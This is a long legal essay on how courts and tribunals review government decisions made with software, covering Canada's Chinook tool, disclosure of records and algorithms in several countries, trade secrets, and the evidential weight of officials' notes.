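Canadian judges have more experience than most with claims that software displaced an official's judgement, because of a tool called Chinook. The immigration department (IRCC) built it in Microsoft Excel to process applications for temporary visas and permits. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) explains that the tool displays information from the department's main case system in one place, so that officers do not have to move between screens. Chinook also helps officers prepare reasons. The department says that it contains no artificial intelligence and neither makes nor recommends decisions. Chinook is separate from the models that sort visitor-visa applications.

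Chinook could still affect a decision without recommending one. An officer who reads only the spreadsheet might miss a document it leaves out, which would be an omission error. An officer who picks from stock phrases might also write reasons that have little to do with the applicant.

The leading case is the Federal Court's *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian who wanted to open a lift-installation business in Canada, argued that the refusal of his work permit was based on artificial intelligence. Justice Brown found that a visa officer had made the decision. He accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, although the department denies that Chinook uses any. He held that this did not matter, because the court had to ask whether the decision was reasonable on the record, and to do otherwise "would elevate process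 over substance". Haghshenas's argument was also difficult to make because the officer had criticised the business plan in some detail in the notes, including its lack of warehouse space.

Later applicants' general objections also failed. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant complained that Chinook can extract information and generate notes faster than a traditional review. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reports that the judge wanted evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to leave out a key consideration or had denied the applicant a hearing, and there was none.

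Another applicant, Espinosa Cotacachi, pointed in 2024 to the speed of her refusal and the similar reasons her relatives had received. The judge answered that the family had relied on the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), nothing showed that the officer had used Chinook. The court added that an applicant needs "clear evidence" that the tool made a decision unfair or unreasonable. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI* suggests that this may be becoming a new standard of proof, though the judge may only have meant that speculation is not enough.

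Applicants have won when they could point to a concrete error. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes were mostly stock language that appeared to come from Chinook. The judge said that such language is not automatically improper, but set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023), the officer did not address the applicant's detailed explanation of her study plan. The judge did not find that Chinook had caused this, but warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application. In *Mehrara* (2024), the judge set the refusal aside for a similar reason, and also did not find that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion.

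*AI and accountability* (Karas, July 2026) still described *Haghshenas* as the leading authority. The approach in *Haghshenas* has a practical advantage: an applicant whose evidence the officer ignored can win without knowing anything about the software. But the remark about process and substance goes too far. Fettering is a fault in how an official decides, and an official who fetters a discretion can still reach a result that looks reasonable. A court that looks only at whether the reasons make sense will miss an officer who deferred to a tool and then wrote a convincing explanation.

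### Proving what applicants cannot see

Applicants reply that they cannot produce clear evidence about a tool they have never seen. Karas accepts that they carry the burden of showing how the technology affected their case, but says they often cannot get the information they need to do so. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools* records that in *Ocran* (2022) the department acknowledged it had not kept the Chinook spreadsheets. *Mehrara* did not entitle applicants to that material, though the judge doubted that routinely deleting it was best practice. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes what applicants are entitled to know about such tools as "not much at all".

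The reply is strong where the agency has destroyed the only evidence. If the officer worked from a spreadsheet that no longer exists, nobody can check whether it included the applicant's study plan. It would be unfair to let the agency rely on a gap it created.

This does not mean courts should presume a fault whenever an official has used software. Chinook mostly rearranges information that officers would otherwise find on other screens, and many refusals would have been the same without it. A reasonable compromise would require the applicant to produce some concrete sign of a problem, such as notes that contradict the file or stock reasons that ignore the main evidence, and the agency then to explain what the officer saw and did. This is close to what Sales proposes for systemic faults. Under this approach, Espinosa Cotacachi would probably still have lost, because the shared documents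 explained why the reasons were similar. An applicant whose refusal reasons described another person's circumstances would have a much better chance.

### When the reviewer uses AI

Reviewers have begun to use AI too, often to summarise or search a long file. Guidance from the judiciary of England and Wales, first issued in December 2023 and also covering tribunal members, says AI may be useful for summarising if the judge checks that the summary is accurate. Judges remain personally responsible for what they issue in their name. In Canada, *When AI Starts Making Administrative Decisions*, a note by the law firm Torkin Manes, discusses how far a tribunal may delegate its decisions to AI and whether a human member must write them, and describes most such questions as unresolved.

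A reviewer should face the same legal limits as the original decision-maker. A tribunal member who adopts an AI's conclusion without thinking has not heard the appeal. Ombudsmen usually only make recommendations, so an investigator who relies on AI is less likely to face a claim of unlawful delegation, but could still overlook evidence of maladministration. For example, a delay may appear in the file only as a gap between two dates, which a summary of events could easily omit.

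Even an accurate summary can make a review less independent, because it determines what the reviewer notices. If it says how far a claimant can walk but not that she needs to rest afterwards, the reviewer may never think to ask. The risk is greater if the agency's official used a similar summary, since both may have missed the same detail. Summaries can also contain false statements. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) criticised the British government for inadequate safeguards against inaccurate information entering asylum decisions. Those tools support original decisions, but an error that enters the file at that stage will still be there when a tribunal reads it.

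The best argument for using AI is that many reviewers do not have time to read the file properly. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes on each debt collector's request for judgment against someone who has not responded to the lawsuit. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, checked 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment entirely. They then built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and links its recommendation to the relevant passage in the documents.

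In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those who did not. The assistant's design probably matters, because in an earlier experiment with 206 law students, which Worledge and colleagues cite, AI summaries of legal complaints made the students neither faster nor better. Highlighting passages in the original text cut their time by 30%, with no measured loss of quality.

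These results favour tools that send the reviewer back to the documents over tools used in place of the documents. But the results come from law students doing fairly mechanical work, such as checking whether a debt was too old or a sworn statement was missing. A benefit appeal may depend on something that no checklist includes, or on whether the claimant is telling the truth. In those cases a tribunal member would do better to read the claimant's account first, and then use the AI to look for documents they missed.

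The person affected should also know about the summary. In *Hussein* (2025), the Federal Court held that lawyers who use generative AI must disclose it and have a human verify the output, after a lawyer cited cases that did not exist. A tribunal could reasonably hold its own members to the same rule. If it gave the parties the summary before the hearing, the claimant could point out what was missing.

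## What must the agency hand over to a tribunal or court?

People who suspect that software got their case wrong can seldom prove it without material that only the agency holds. Lawyers use "the record" to mean the material that the original decision-maker had and that the agency must give the reviewer. The rules about records were developed for paper files, which usually included a letter or memo showing the official's reasoning, whereas software can leave much more material than that or none at all.

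Tomlinson, Sheridan and Harkens, in *Judicial Review Evidence in the Era of the Digital State*, describe how the EU Settlement Scheme, which let EU citizens stay in the UK after Brexit, left very little evidence of its automated checks. The Home Office sent each applicant's name, date of birth and national insurance number to the tax and benefits departments, and its software used the matching data to work out whether the person had lived in the country continuously. The result was a pass, a partial pass or a fail. The Home Office did not keep records of the checks, so nobody could audit them later. Applicants who did not pass had to send a caseworker more evidence without knowing what the databases had shown.

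### What a full record would contain

The table shows what a complete record might look like for the elderly man whose council used software to set his home care at ten hours a week.

| Item | Example | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The answers an official entered about his mobility and meals | Whether they describe him correctly |
| Data sources | The interview, doctor's letter or database behind each answer | Where a wrong answer came from |
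| Rule or model version | The formula in force on the day of the assessment | Whether the council applied the right rules |
| Output | Ten hours, divided between his various needs | Which need received too little time |
| Thresholds | The score at which he would get more hours | How much a small error matters |
| Flags | A warning that his case is unusual | Whether the official followed it up |
| Overrides | Any change the official made to the figure | Whether she used her own judgement |
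| Logs | The times at which she opened documents and approved the result | Whether she opened the doctor's letter first |
| Staff notes | Her comments on the case | What reasons she recorded |

A reviewer may also need evidence about the tool itself, such as test results and known error rates. Tomlinson and colleagues expect court challenges to automated systems to rely more on evidence of how agencies designed them. An individual's case file will rarely contain this evidence.

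### What each kind of review obtains

The main disclosure rules in Canada, Britain, Australia and the United States refer generally to relevant documents, the file or the record, and do not list these items.

| Review | What the agency must supply | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial review of immigration decisions, Canada | A certified tribunal record, with the decision, reasons and all relevant documents the decision-maker has or controls | Court rules |
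| Judicial review, England and Wales | A full and accurate explanation of how it made the decision | Common law |
| Benefit appeal, Britain | Copies of all relevant documents it holds | Tribunal rules |
| Merits review, Australia | A statement of reasons and all relevant documents it holds, normally within 28 days | Statute |
| Judicial review of federal agencies, US | The whole record that was before the agency | Statute |
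| Medicaid hearing, US | Access to the person's case file and electronic account, and to all documents the agency will use at the hearing | Federal regulation |

Under all these rules except the English one, a claimant should normally get the inputs, the output and the official's final notes as of right, because these are usually in the claimant's file. The software version, thresholds and logs are more likely to be held by a technical team or a contractor, and the claimant may have to argue that they are relevant.

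That argument should be easier to make in the Australian tribunal, which must receive whatever is relevant to its own review, not just what the official saw. An Australian statement of reasons must also set out the findings on important questions of fact and refer to the evidence for them. "The system calculated ten hours" would hardly be enough. But a tribunal that decides a case afresh may not need to know why the software calculated ten hours, since it can assess the man's needs itself. A court often receives less material than the tribunal, even though it has more reason to examine the software because it must decide whether the agency decided lawfully.

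In the United States, a federal agency could argue that its code was never part of the record because the official saw only the score. Courts also generally presume that the record an agency certifies is complete. The Medicaid regulation, 42 CFR 431.242, is more useful to an individual because it lets people examine their file before and during the hearing, and question or refute any evidence against them.

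In England, the duty of candour requires the agency to disclose even facts that harm its own case. A senior judge said in 1986 that judicial review should proceed with all the cards face up on the table, since most of them start in the authority's hands. The agency usually discloses the facts in a witness statement with the most important documents attached, and the court can order it to produce more if the case cannot be decided fairly otherwise. This works well when the witness knows how the decision was made, but an official who honestly says she considered a score from software may not know how the software produced it. The duty does not yet include audits of algorithms, but Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) propose in *The Inscrutable Code* that it should, so that courts learn about the system and the data behind it.

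### Mehrara's request for the Chinook material

Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian, applied for a permit to study for a master's degree in Canada. A visa officer refused her application, doubting that she would go home afterwards. According to the officer's notes, the file was processed with the help of Chinook, the immigration department's Excel-based tool. Mehrara argued that the certified record was incomplete because the department had not kept Chinook's output, and that the court could not review the refusal properly without it.

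The Federal Court of Canada's *Judgment and Reasons* (2024) explains why she did not get the material. The normal way to obtain missing documents is a motion under Rule 17 of the immigration court rules. Her lawyers had not brought one because they thought it was pointless to ask for something the department had deleted. Justice Battista thought a motion was still the proper route but decided the question as if they had brought one.

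The test was whether the material was relevant to what Mehrara alleged. Her complaint was essentially that the refusal did not fit her evidence, and the judge could decide that by comparing the evidence with the reasons for the refusal. He then considered the three things she wanted.

The first was the officer's working notes, which a Chinook manual compares to Post-it notes. Officers write them while handling a file, and their final notes supersede them. The judge held that the working notes were not reasons for the decision. They might show what an officer was thinking at some point, but thoughts left out of the reasons were marginally relevant at most. He added that judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to examine them all.

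Mehrara also wanted the risk indicators, which alert officers to trends that worry the department. Some come from a tool that searches past applications for patterns linked to problems such as fraud. The judge accepted that bias could arise if the tool produced bad categories and Chinook then imported them, although there was evidence of safeguards against this. But the main case system showed "N/A" for Mehrara's application, meaning the application had no indicators. The officer also testified that she did not know what they were.

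The third item was the Chinook spreadsheet, which combined the notes, indicators and application details. Everything in it except the working notes was also in the main case system, and the judge found no evidence that it generated its own statistics. He therefore saw no need for the department to produce it.

Mehrara also asked the court to stop presuming, in every Chinook case, that the officer had considered all the evidence. The judge refused, but said that applicants can rebut the presumption without seeing the whole file if the reasons ignore important evidence. She won on roughly that ground, because the officer had not explained why they thought her detailed study plan made no sense, or why they thought she had less reason to return to Iran when her husband was staying there. The judge sent the case to a different officer.

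He ended by warning that deleting all Chinook-generated material every day, as the department did, "may not reflect best practice". The record was complete enough for this case, he said, but might not be in others, particularly those with risk indicators.

The result is defensible, since Mehrara did not need the material to win. But someone whose refusal looks sound could lose because of the relevance test. Suppose an officer writes in a working note that an applicant resembles last week's fraudsters, then gives only a weak bank balance as the reason for refusal. The applicant doesn't know about the note, so has no basis to allege that it influenced the decision. Without that allegation, the note is not relevant, and the department will have deleted it by the time anyone suspects something.

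### Courts that demanded more

The Dutch Council of State (Raad van State), the country's highest general administrative court, put the duty to disclose on the government from the start. An environmental group had challenged permits for six farms near protected peatlands. Regulations quoted in the court's ruling, *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), required the authorities to use software called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a project would deposit on vulnerable habitats and how much of the available nitrogen allowance the project should receive.

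*Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019) explains that the Council thought objectors faced a "black box". They could not see the choices, data and assumptions behind a permit, so they could not contest it on equal terms. The responsible ministers therefore had to publish all of these in full, in good time and without being asked. The information had to be good enough for objectors or their experts to challenge it, and for a court to review the permits.

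The government had already published 190 factsheets about AERIUS, but the Council found many gaps. The ministers had not shown how they arrived at the percentage of farms expected to close. They had not published the calculations behind an exemption for projects that deposit less than 0.05 mol of nitrogen per hectare a year. They also had not explained how the software allowed for farmers moving animals closer to the peatlands.

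RIVM, the public institute that runs AERIUS, found in its own research that the software handled emissions and modelled deposits correctly. Even if that is right, objectors would still have to take the institute's word for it. The Council decided the case on another point. The Court of Justice answered the Council's questions about EU nature law in November 2018, according to the Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/3/R2* (2019), and the Council then held that the nitrogen programme could not support the permits.

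Benhadi sees the disclosure duty as part of a line of cases. In 2015 the Council dealt with a noise study for a ring road in Groningen. Objectors had maps and some data but not the model's coordinates, which an expert would need to reproduce the results. The minister said the expert could have asked for the data or made an appointment to see it. The Council held that, despite the dataset's size, the minister should have attached the data to the study, published it digitally or, failing that, told people where to inspect it.

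The Dutch duty is much stronger than the Canadian one because it applies regardless of what the objector alleges. However, the Council imposed it "in this case", which concerned scientific assumptions that affected many permits. A single benefit decision might not require disclosure as extensive as the 190 factsheets.

*K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned software that Idaho's Medicaid programme used to set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities who lived outside institutions. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and made further adjustments. When the state cut people's budgets, it refused to disclose the formula and called the reasons "trade secrets", according to the ACLU of Idaho, which represented them. A court order then made the state release the documents it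 had used in its calculations.

The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) also held that limits on participants' use of a scoring booklet violated due process. Assessors used the booklet, which was about 20 pages long, to rate how well a person could do things such as copy a circle or ask for food. They then transferred the scores by hand to worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at particular questions and answers but could not copy them, and hearing officers would not make the state produce the booklet at a hearing. The judge reasoned that participants could not prove an error in a document they could not use. He ordered a plan that would let them see the parts they needed and show those parts to the hearing officer.

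A federal judge in Texas reached a similar view in a case about teachers. Houston's school district paid a private company, SAS, to calculate how much each teacher had improved students' test results, and used low scores as grounds for dismissal. Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of their students, but not the code or all the data. The district did not check the scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them despite having far more access than any teacher, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017).

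The judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. An appeal court held that this was unfair, even though they could question the laboratory's director about its methods. The Houston judge thought the teachers were in the same position.

This was a pretrial ruling, not a final judgment. The judge refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim but dismissed their other claims, including one that the scores were irrational. The parties settled in October 2017 (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*). The American Federation of Teachers said that in practice the settlement ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor that could meet the court's standards.

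The controllers whose urine samples were missing had no defence unless they could check the test, because it was the only meaningful evidence against them. In the dispute over Chinook, by contrast, Mehrara could challenge the officer's written reasons with her own evidence. The argument for disclosing how software works is therefore strongest when its output is the main evidence, as it was in Houston and Idaho. It is weaker when an official has given reasons that can be assessed without the software.

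The Court of Justice set a different rule in *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 case about screening airline passengers. While an authority is handling a case, the person need not see the screening criteria, but must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to go to court. Once the case is in court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. The person must be able to examine them too, unless this would threaten state security. The ruling binds EU countries when they screen passengers, but would be only persuasive in a benefits case.

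### Trade secrets

In Idaho, the booklet's publisher feared that copying would cost it sales and that people would learn which answers to give. The judge thought a protective order, which limits what people may do with a document, could address most of these concerns. The state could also limit access to the scoring pages and worksheets in dispute.

The Houston judge accepted that the teachers could not force SAS to reveal its secrets, but he said that secrecy did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. If the secrecy and those rights were incompatible, the proper remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". An agency that buys secret software may therefore be unable to use the results.

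In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case involving trade secrets, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she could not be relied on to pay. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held that the credit company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, how it had actually used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

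If a company thinks that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. The Court also ruled out national laws that always put trade secrets first. Like the right to human intervention, the right to an explanation binds government agencies but covers only decisions that software made alone.

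The ruling helps people who want an explanation they can understand. An expert who has to check the calculation still needs the formula, though the customer may not.

### Deliberative secrecy

Canadian law usually protects decision-makers' internal deliberations from a court's scrutiny unless there is some reason to suspect they acted unlawfully. According to Administrative Law Matters, *Mehrara* is consistent with this rule. There is a good argument for protecting an officer's passing thoughts, because officials who expected to defend every note in court might stop writing down their doubts, which could make their decisions worse.

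This argument does not apply to most of what software produces, because a program calculates the same score whether or not a judge will read it. The score an official receives is more like an expert's report than a private thought, and courts routinely expect to see expert reports that influenced a decision. Logs and thresholds do not reveal anyone's deliberations either, although a log may show that no official deliberated.

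Administrative Law Matters concludes that judicial review is a poor way to find out how government uses software, and suggests information requests and new legislation instead. Two British rulings from 2026 show that information requests also have limits.

### Fraud controls and cost

In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, for its data protection impact assessments of profiling and artificial intelligence in a counter-fraud unit. These assessments are supposed to identify the risks a project poses to people's data. The department refused because it thought the details would help fraudsters. After the information regulator became involved, the department released redacted versions, and Hurfurt appealed for more. The First-tier Tribunal dismissed his appeal in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), almost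 four years after the request.

The tribunal did not accept everything the department said, and it did not give significant weight to the department's own opinion of the danger. The department had cited two large benefit frauds, but nothing suggested that the criminals in either had known how the department processed data. The tribunal also criticised the assessments for mixing risks to people's data with risks to the department's systems. Much of the material should not have been in them, and the poor drafting made the rest harder to release because it would have been meaningless on its own.

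The objection about fraud is much weaker in a benefit appeal than in a Freedom of Information request, where information is released to the whole world without conditions. Even there, the tribunal read the assessments in full and held part of the hearing in private. A tribunal hearing a benefit appeal could perhaps examine a fraud threshold in a similar way. Claimants kept out of the room cannot answer evidence they have not heard, so this should be a last resort, confined to items that would really help a fraudster. Showing a claimant the income the department recorded for her would not do so.

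The central issue in the second ruling was money. A man named Lotz asked the department how it chose when to tell each person on older benefits to move to Universal Credit. The department said it had given him everything it held, and the information regulator believed it. The tribunal then asked more detailed questions and learned that three teams held further material. One had the code, another set the selection criteria and a third managed the transfer of data. More than 100 entries in a system for tracking software changes also related to the tribunal's questions.

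In *Lotz v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the department estimated that extracting its selection code in a usable form would take another 70 hours. The First-tier Tribunal found that the department held the information but did not have to provide it, because central government can refuse information requests that would take more than 24 hours. This limit does not apply to disclosure in an appeal, but a department that needs 70 hours to extract its code would struggle to explain an old decision to any reviewer.

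### Running the case again

Code is not much use to a tribunal member who cannot read it. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that a system can be opaque because someone keeps it secret, because only programmers understand it, or because it is too complex for anyone to follow. Handing over the code solves only the first of these problems. Even an expert cannot tell from the code alone what happened in a particular case.

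A different weakness of written business rules is that the software may not follow them. Under Australia's amended law, an official was supposed to choose whether to cancel job seekers' payments, but the computer was still cancelling them automatically.

The inputs can mislead too. Benhadi mentions a 2014 Dutch noise case in which someone had entered a correction that the rules did not allow, but the program automatically ignored it. A reviewer with only the inputs would have found an error that had no effect on the result.

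The reviewer therefore needs to be able to rerun the case with the original inputs and the version of the software in use at the time. Suppose the council assessed the elderly man in March and updated its software in April. If the tribunal runs his answers through the April version and gets twelve hours, it cannot tell whether the council made a mistake in March or changed the rules afterwards. The March version should give exactly the original ten hours. If it doesn't, an input may be missing, or someone may have changed the result by hand.

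If it does give ten, the tribunal can change one answer at a time. If adding his falls at night raises the figure to thirteen, the dispute about the doctor's letter affects three hours a week. If the figure stays at ten, the software takes no account of night-time falls, and he should challenge the rules rather than the answers the official entered.

Rerunning a single decision is easy if the software treats each person separately and the agency saves the version and inputs with each decision. This was not possible in Houston, where correcting one teacher's score meant rerunning the analysis for the entire school district, which cost extra and could change everyone else's score. The judge concluded that no teacher could verify a score without the data behind every teacher's score. Individual teachers could hardly expect to receive every student's results, but an independent expert might be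 able to check such a system under a protective order. Software that writes summaries with generative AI may produce different text each time, so the agency has to keep the text that the official read.

Getting the same answer twice shows only that the software followed its rules. Robodebt's income averaging would have produced the same unlawful debt every time. Rerunning one person's budget through the Idaho tool would not have revealed its problems either. The state started with 3,512 participant records, but so many had errors or gaps that it could use only 733 to build the tool. The state knew it should recalculate the tool every year but had not. Its own staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. The plaintiffs' lawyers established much of this by questioning the state's analyst and managers under oath.

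## How much weight do staff notes and reason codes carry?

Much of a benefits or immigration file usually consists of staff notes, the entries officials make while handling a case. It also contains reason codes, short standard labels for the grounds of a decision. The woman whose benefit stopped after a data match found an account in her name says the money in it is her mother's. The official who confirmed that decision might have written: "Phoned claimant 14:10, no answer. Money in account is hers. Mother story is the usual excuse. Refuse, over savings limit."

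This note could serve four purposes. A court could read it as the reasons for the decision. The agency could cite it to prove that the official phoned the woman, or that the money is hers. She could cite the words "the usual excuse" as a sign of the official's state of mind. A note may be good evidence for one purpose and nearly worthless for another. This one is fairly good evidence of why the official refused her, but very weak evidence of whose money it is, because the official only asserts that it is hers.

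Canadian courts have worked out these distinctions in the most detail, largely because visa officers often explain their decisions in computer notes and do not always give evidence afterwards.

### Notes as the reasons for a decision

Mavis Baker came to Canada from Jamaica as a visitor in 1981 and stayed. She had four children there, and doctors later diagnosed her with paranoid schizophrenia. After the authorities ordered her deportation in 1992, she asked to apply for permanent residence without leaving the country. A junior immigration officer, Lorenz, summarised her application and recommended refusal. A senior officer, Caden, considered the summary and refused the application without giving reasons.

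In *Baker v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that fairness required some form of reasons for a decision so critical to Baker's future, and it accepted Lorenz's notes as those reasons. The government therefore did not lose for failing to give reasons, but it had to defend what the notes said. They seemed to link Baker's illness, her training as a domestic worker and her number of children to a conclusion that she would always be a strain on the welfare system. The judges found an appearance of bias. Although Caden had made the final decision, Lorenz's apparent bias still mattered because he had played a significant part in it.

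The same should be true when an official adopts a recommendation written by software and adds nothing. If the agency wants a court to accept the software's text as its reasons, it must take responsibility for any prejudice or mistake in that text.

Courts now apply this approach to the Canada Revenue Agency's reviews of pandemic benefits. In *Aryan* (2022), the Federal Court treated a reviewer's notes as part of the reasons. It did so again in 2026 in the case of Zachery Amero, who complained that his refusal contained only standard language. The court read the refusal together with the second reviewer's report and notes, and found the reasons adequate.

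Staff notes can supply details that a refusal letter leaves out, as in the case of Josué Roussel, a teacher. His letter gave two grounds: that he was out of work "for reasons other than COVID-19", and that he had been able to work but had not looked for work. In their notes, agency staff explained that his job had ended on 7 June 2019, long before the pandemic, and that his two letters about job-hunting were dated 15 December 2020, after the periods for which he had claimed. The Federal Court (2024) treated the notes as an integral part of the decision and dismissed his case.

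This is a realistic way to read decisions that agencies make in large numbers. It would be wasteful to send Roussel's case back just so an official could copy the dates from the file into a letter. But people usually have only the letter when they have to decide whether to challenge a refusal. The agency also changed its grounds for refusing Roussel. It first raised the ground about looking for work in its third and last decision, so he had no chance to answer it there.

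Courts treat only some entries as part of the reasons. In *Mehrara*, the case about Chinook's deleted material, the Federal Court (2024) excluded working notes because officers do not write them to justify a decision. This is sensible, because an officer who writes "possible fraud?", makes inquiries and drops the idea should not have to defend the suspicion as if it were a finding.

### Notes as proof of an event or a fact

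Hossein Tajgardoon, a civil engineer and former Iranian ambassador, applied to immigrate to Canada and scored 69 of the 70 points he needed. The visa officer's notes described their interview, but the government did not file a sworn statement from the officer. Tajgardoon objected that the notes were hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they say.

Justice Pelletier largely agreed in the Federal Court case *Tajgardoon v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (2000). He said whether a court can admit notes always depends on why they are offered. An applicant may use them against the government, much as one side in a lawsuit may rely on the other side's admissions. The government may not use them to prove its own version of events unless the officer swears to them or an exception to the hearsay rule applies.

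The government argued that the notes were trustworthy because the officer had written them at the time. The judge replied that the only evidence of this was the notes themselves, so the argument was circular. He also thought the government could probably get an affidavit from its own officer more easily than an applicant abroad could prepare one. Applicants who swear an affidavit can be cross-examined, and he saw no reason to exempt the officer.

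Earlier in 2000, another judge had reached a similar view in *Chou*, holding that notes could serve as the reasons but did not prove the facts they recorded. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 2001. The rule appears again in *Hoang* (2011), which Alexi's *What is the effect of the CAIPS notes on an affidavit?* quotes. (CAIPS was the immigration department's computer system at the time.)

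Alexi, a legal research company, also reproduces a passage in which a court applied the rule to notes of a phone call. The government had attached the notes to an affidavit from an assistant in its lawyers' office. The court held that this did not prove that anyone had called the applicant or told him the purpose of his interview. The assistant could presumably confirm that the notes were in the file, but had not made the call.

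Notes can sometimes be admitted as evidence under a section of the Canada Evidence Act that covers records made in the ordinary course of business. But a judge who admits a note need not believe it. Charles Okpara, a Nigerian, applied for permanent residence as his Canadian mother's dependent child. To qualify, he needed to have been studying full-time without a break. According to the notes, he said when he handed in his documents that he was "now waiting to do national service". He swore that he had never said this, and that he had told the person at the visa office about his application to a computer school.

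The officer who refused Okpara had not taken part in that conversation; someone else had received the documents and written the note. Okpara's lawyer accepted that the notes were business records, but the Federal Court (2008) found that the government had not proved the statement. Okpara had denied it on oath, and the government had not cross-examined him. The judge set the refusal aside.

An affidavit may not always add much to a note made on the day. An officer who handles thousands of cases will probably not remember one phone call a year later, so the note is likely to be better evidence than the officer's memory. The officer can still explain whether they write up calls immediately and whether colleagues can edit the entry. A log from the phone system would often be better evidence than either the note or the affidavit.

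The Federal Court found that Amero had missed his scheduled call with the reviewer on 16 July 2025 and rung after she had finished work. She worked from 7 am to 3 pm Pacific time. Amero offered screenshots showing six calls to a number between 3:32 pm and 6:59 pm that day, but the court refused to admit them because they had not been before the reviewer.

Amero worked in Canada's Maritime provinces, where the time is four hours ahead of Pacific time. If his phone displayed local time and the number was the reviewer's, all six calls came within her working hours, the last a minute before they ended. The court did not discuss this in its judgment. The rule against new evidence has an exception for procedural faults that the record does not show, and the screenshots might have qualified, but Amero had no lawyer and made no argument about admitting them. Someone should have checked the time zone,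 though he might have lost anyway, since he had nearly two more weeks to call or to send in his missing invoices.

Notes about a person's circumstances need similar care, because officials often copy them from somewhere else. Under Robodebt, an official's note of a claimant's averaged fortnightly income would only have repeated the software's figure, so it would not have been independent evidence that the figure was right.

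### Notes as a sign of the official's state of mind

A remark in a note can help the person affected, since officials seldom admit to prejudice in a formal letter. In Tajgardoon's case, the officer wrote that Tajgardoon was not "a very congenial character" and that his failure to learn Dutch or German while working abroad reflected badly on his adaptability. The Federal Court set the refusal aside because the officer had given too much importance to languages, ignored the rest of a varied career, and counted Tajgardoon's age against him twice.

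A working note may be useful here even though it is not part of the reasons. If the official in the bank-data case writes "the usual excuse" in a temporary note and then produces a polite, logical refusal, the refusal is still logical, but the note may show that he rejected the woman's account because of what other claimants had told him. *Mehrara* does not rule this out, because the judge was considering how working notes bear on an officer's reasons, not on the officer's impartiality.

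A blunt phrase is not always evidence of a closed mind. Officials write in shorthand, and "usual excuse" might mean only that the explanation was common and needed checking. The rest of the file should help show what the official meant. The remark was probably harmless if he then asked for the mother's bank statements, but it looks much worse if he refused the claim two minutes later.

Notes drafted by software make this harder to judge. If an AI summary describes the woman's account as implausible, that word is evidence of what the official thought only if he adopted it. A record of his edits could help, because an official who deleted "implausible" had evidently read the summary carefully.

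### Reasons supplied after a challenge

An agency whose reasons look weak may try to improve them once the case reaches court. A Canadian visa officer did this after refusing a family from Bangladesh. The son already living in Canada had first given his brother's birth year as 1980, and later as 1986. A 1986 birth would have made the brother young enough to immigrate as a dependent child, but the officer did not believe that date. After the family went to court, she explained why in a detailed affidavit.

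In *Khatun* (2011), the Federal Court refused to let the affidavit add to the reasons, but accepted the officer's earlier notes. In them, she had recorded that the son also gave his brother's age as 19 in 2000, which fitted a birth year of 1980 and made a slip of the pen less likely. The family lost, although the judge said that no evidence supported the officer's claim in the notes that people in Bangladesh could easily obtain fraudulent school documents. The notes explained why she distrusted the school records but did not prove that she was right to.

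England has a similar rule. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a man who had left Greece with his family applied for homelessness assistance, saying they had been harassed there. In its refusal letter, the council said it was not satisfied that the harassment had happened. In court, its officer said instead that the family could reasonably have stayed in their home even if it had. The Court of Appeal would not accept the new reason. It said a court may admit evidence to clarify the original reasons, for instance where a word is missing, but should be very cautious about letting an agency change them.

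The leading American case is *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. It relied on rules that courts had developed for people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that those rules did not support the order. The Commission later defended the order on the basis of its expertise. The Court rejected that defence because a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. The Commission then reconsidered the case, reached the same result using its expertise, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947.

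Under these rules, an agency can use a better reason only by making a new decision, which the person can then answer. If it could replace its reasons in court, it would have little incentive to get them right the first time. A fair objection is that a new decision wastes time if the result will be the same, and English courts must normally refuse a remedy when it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different.

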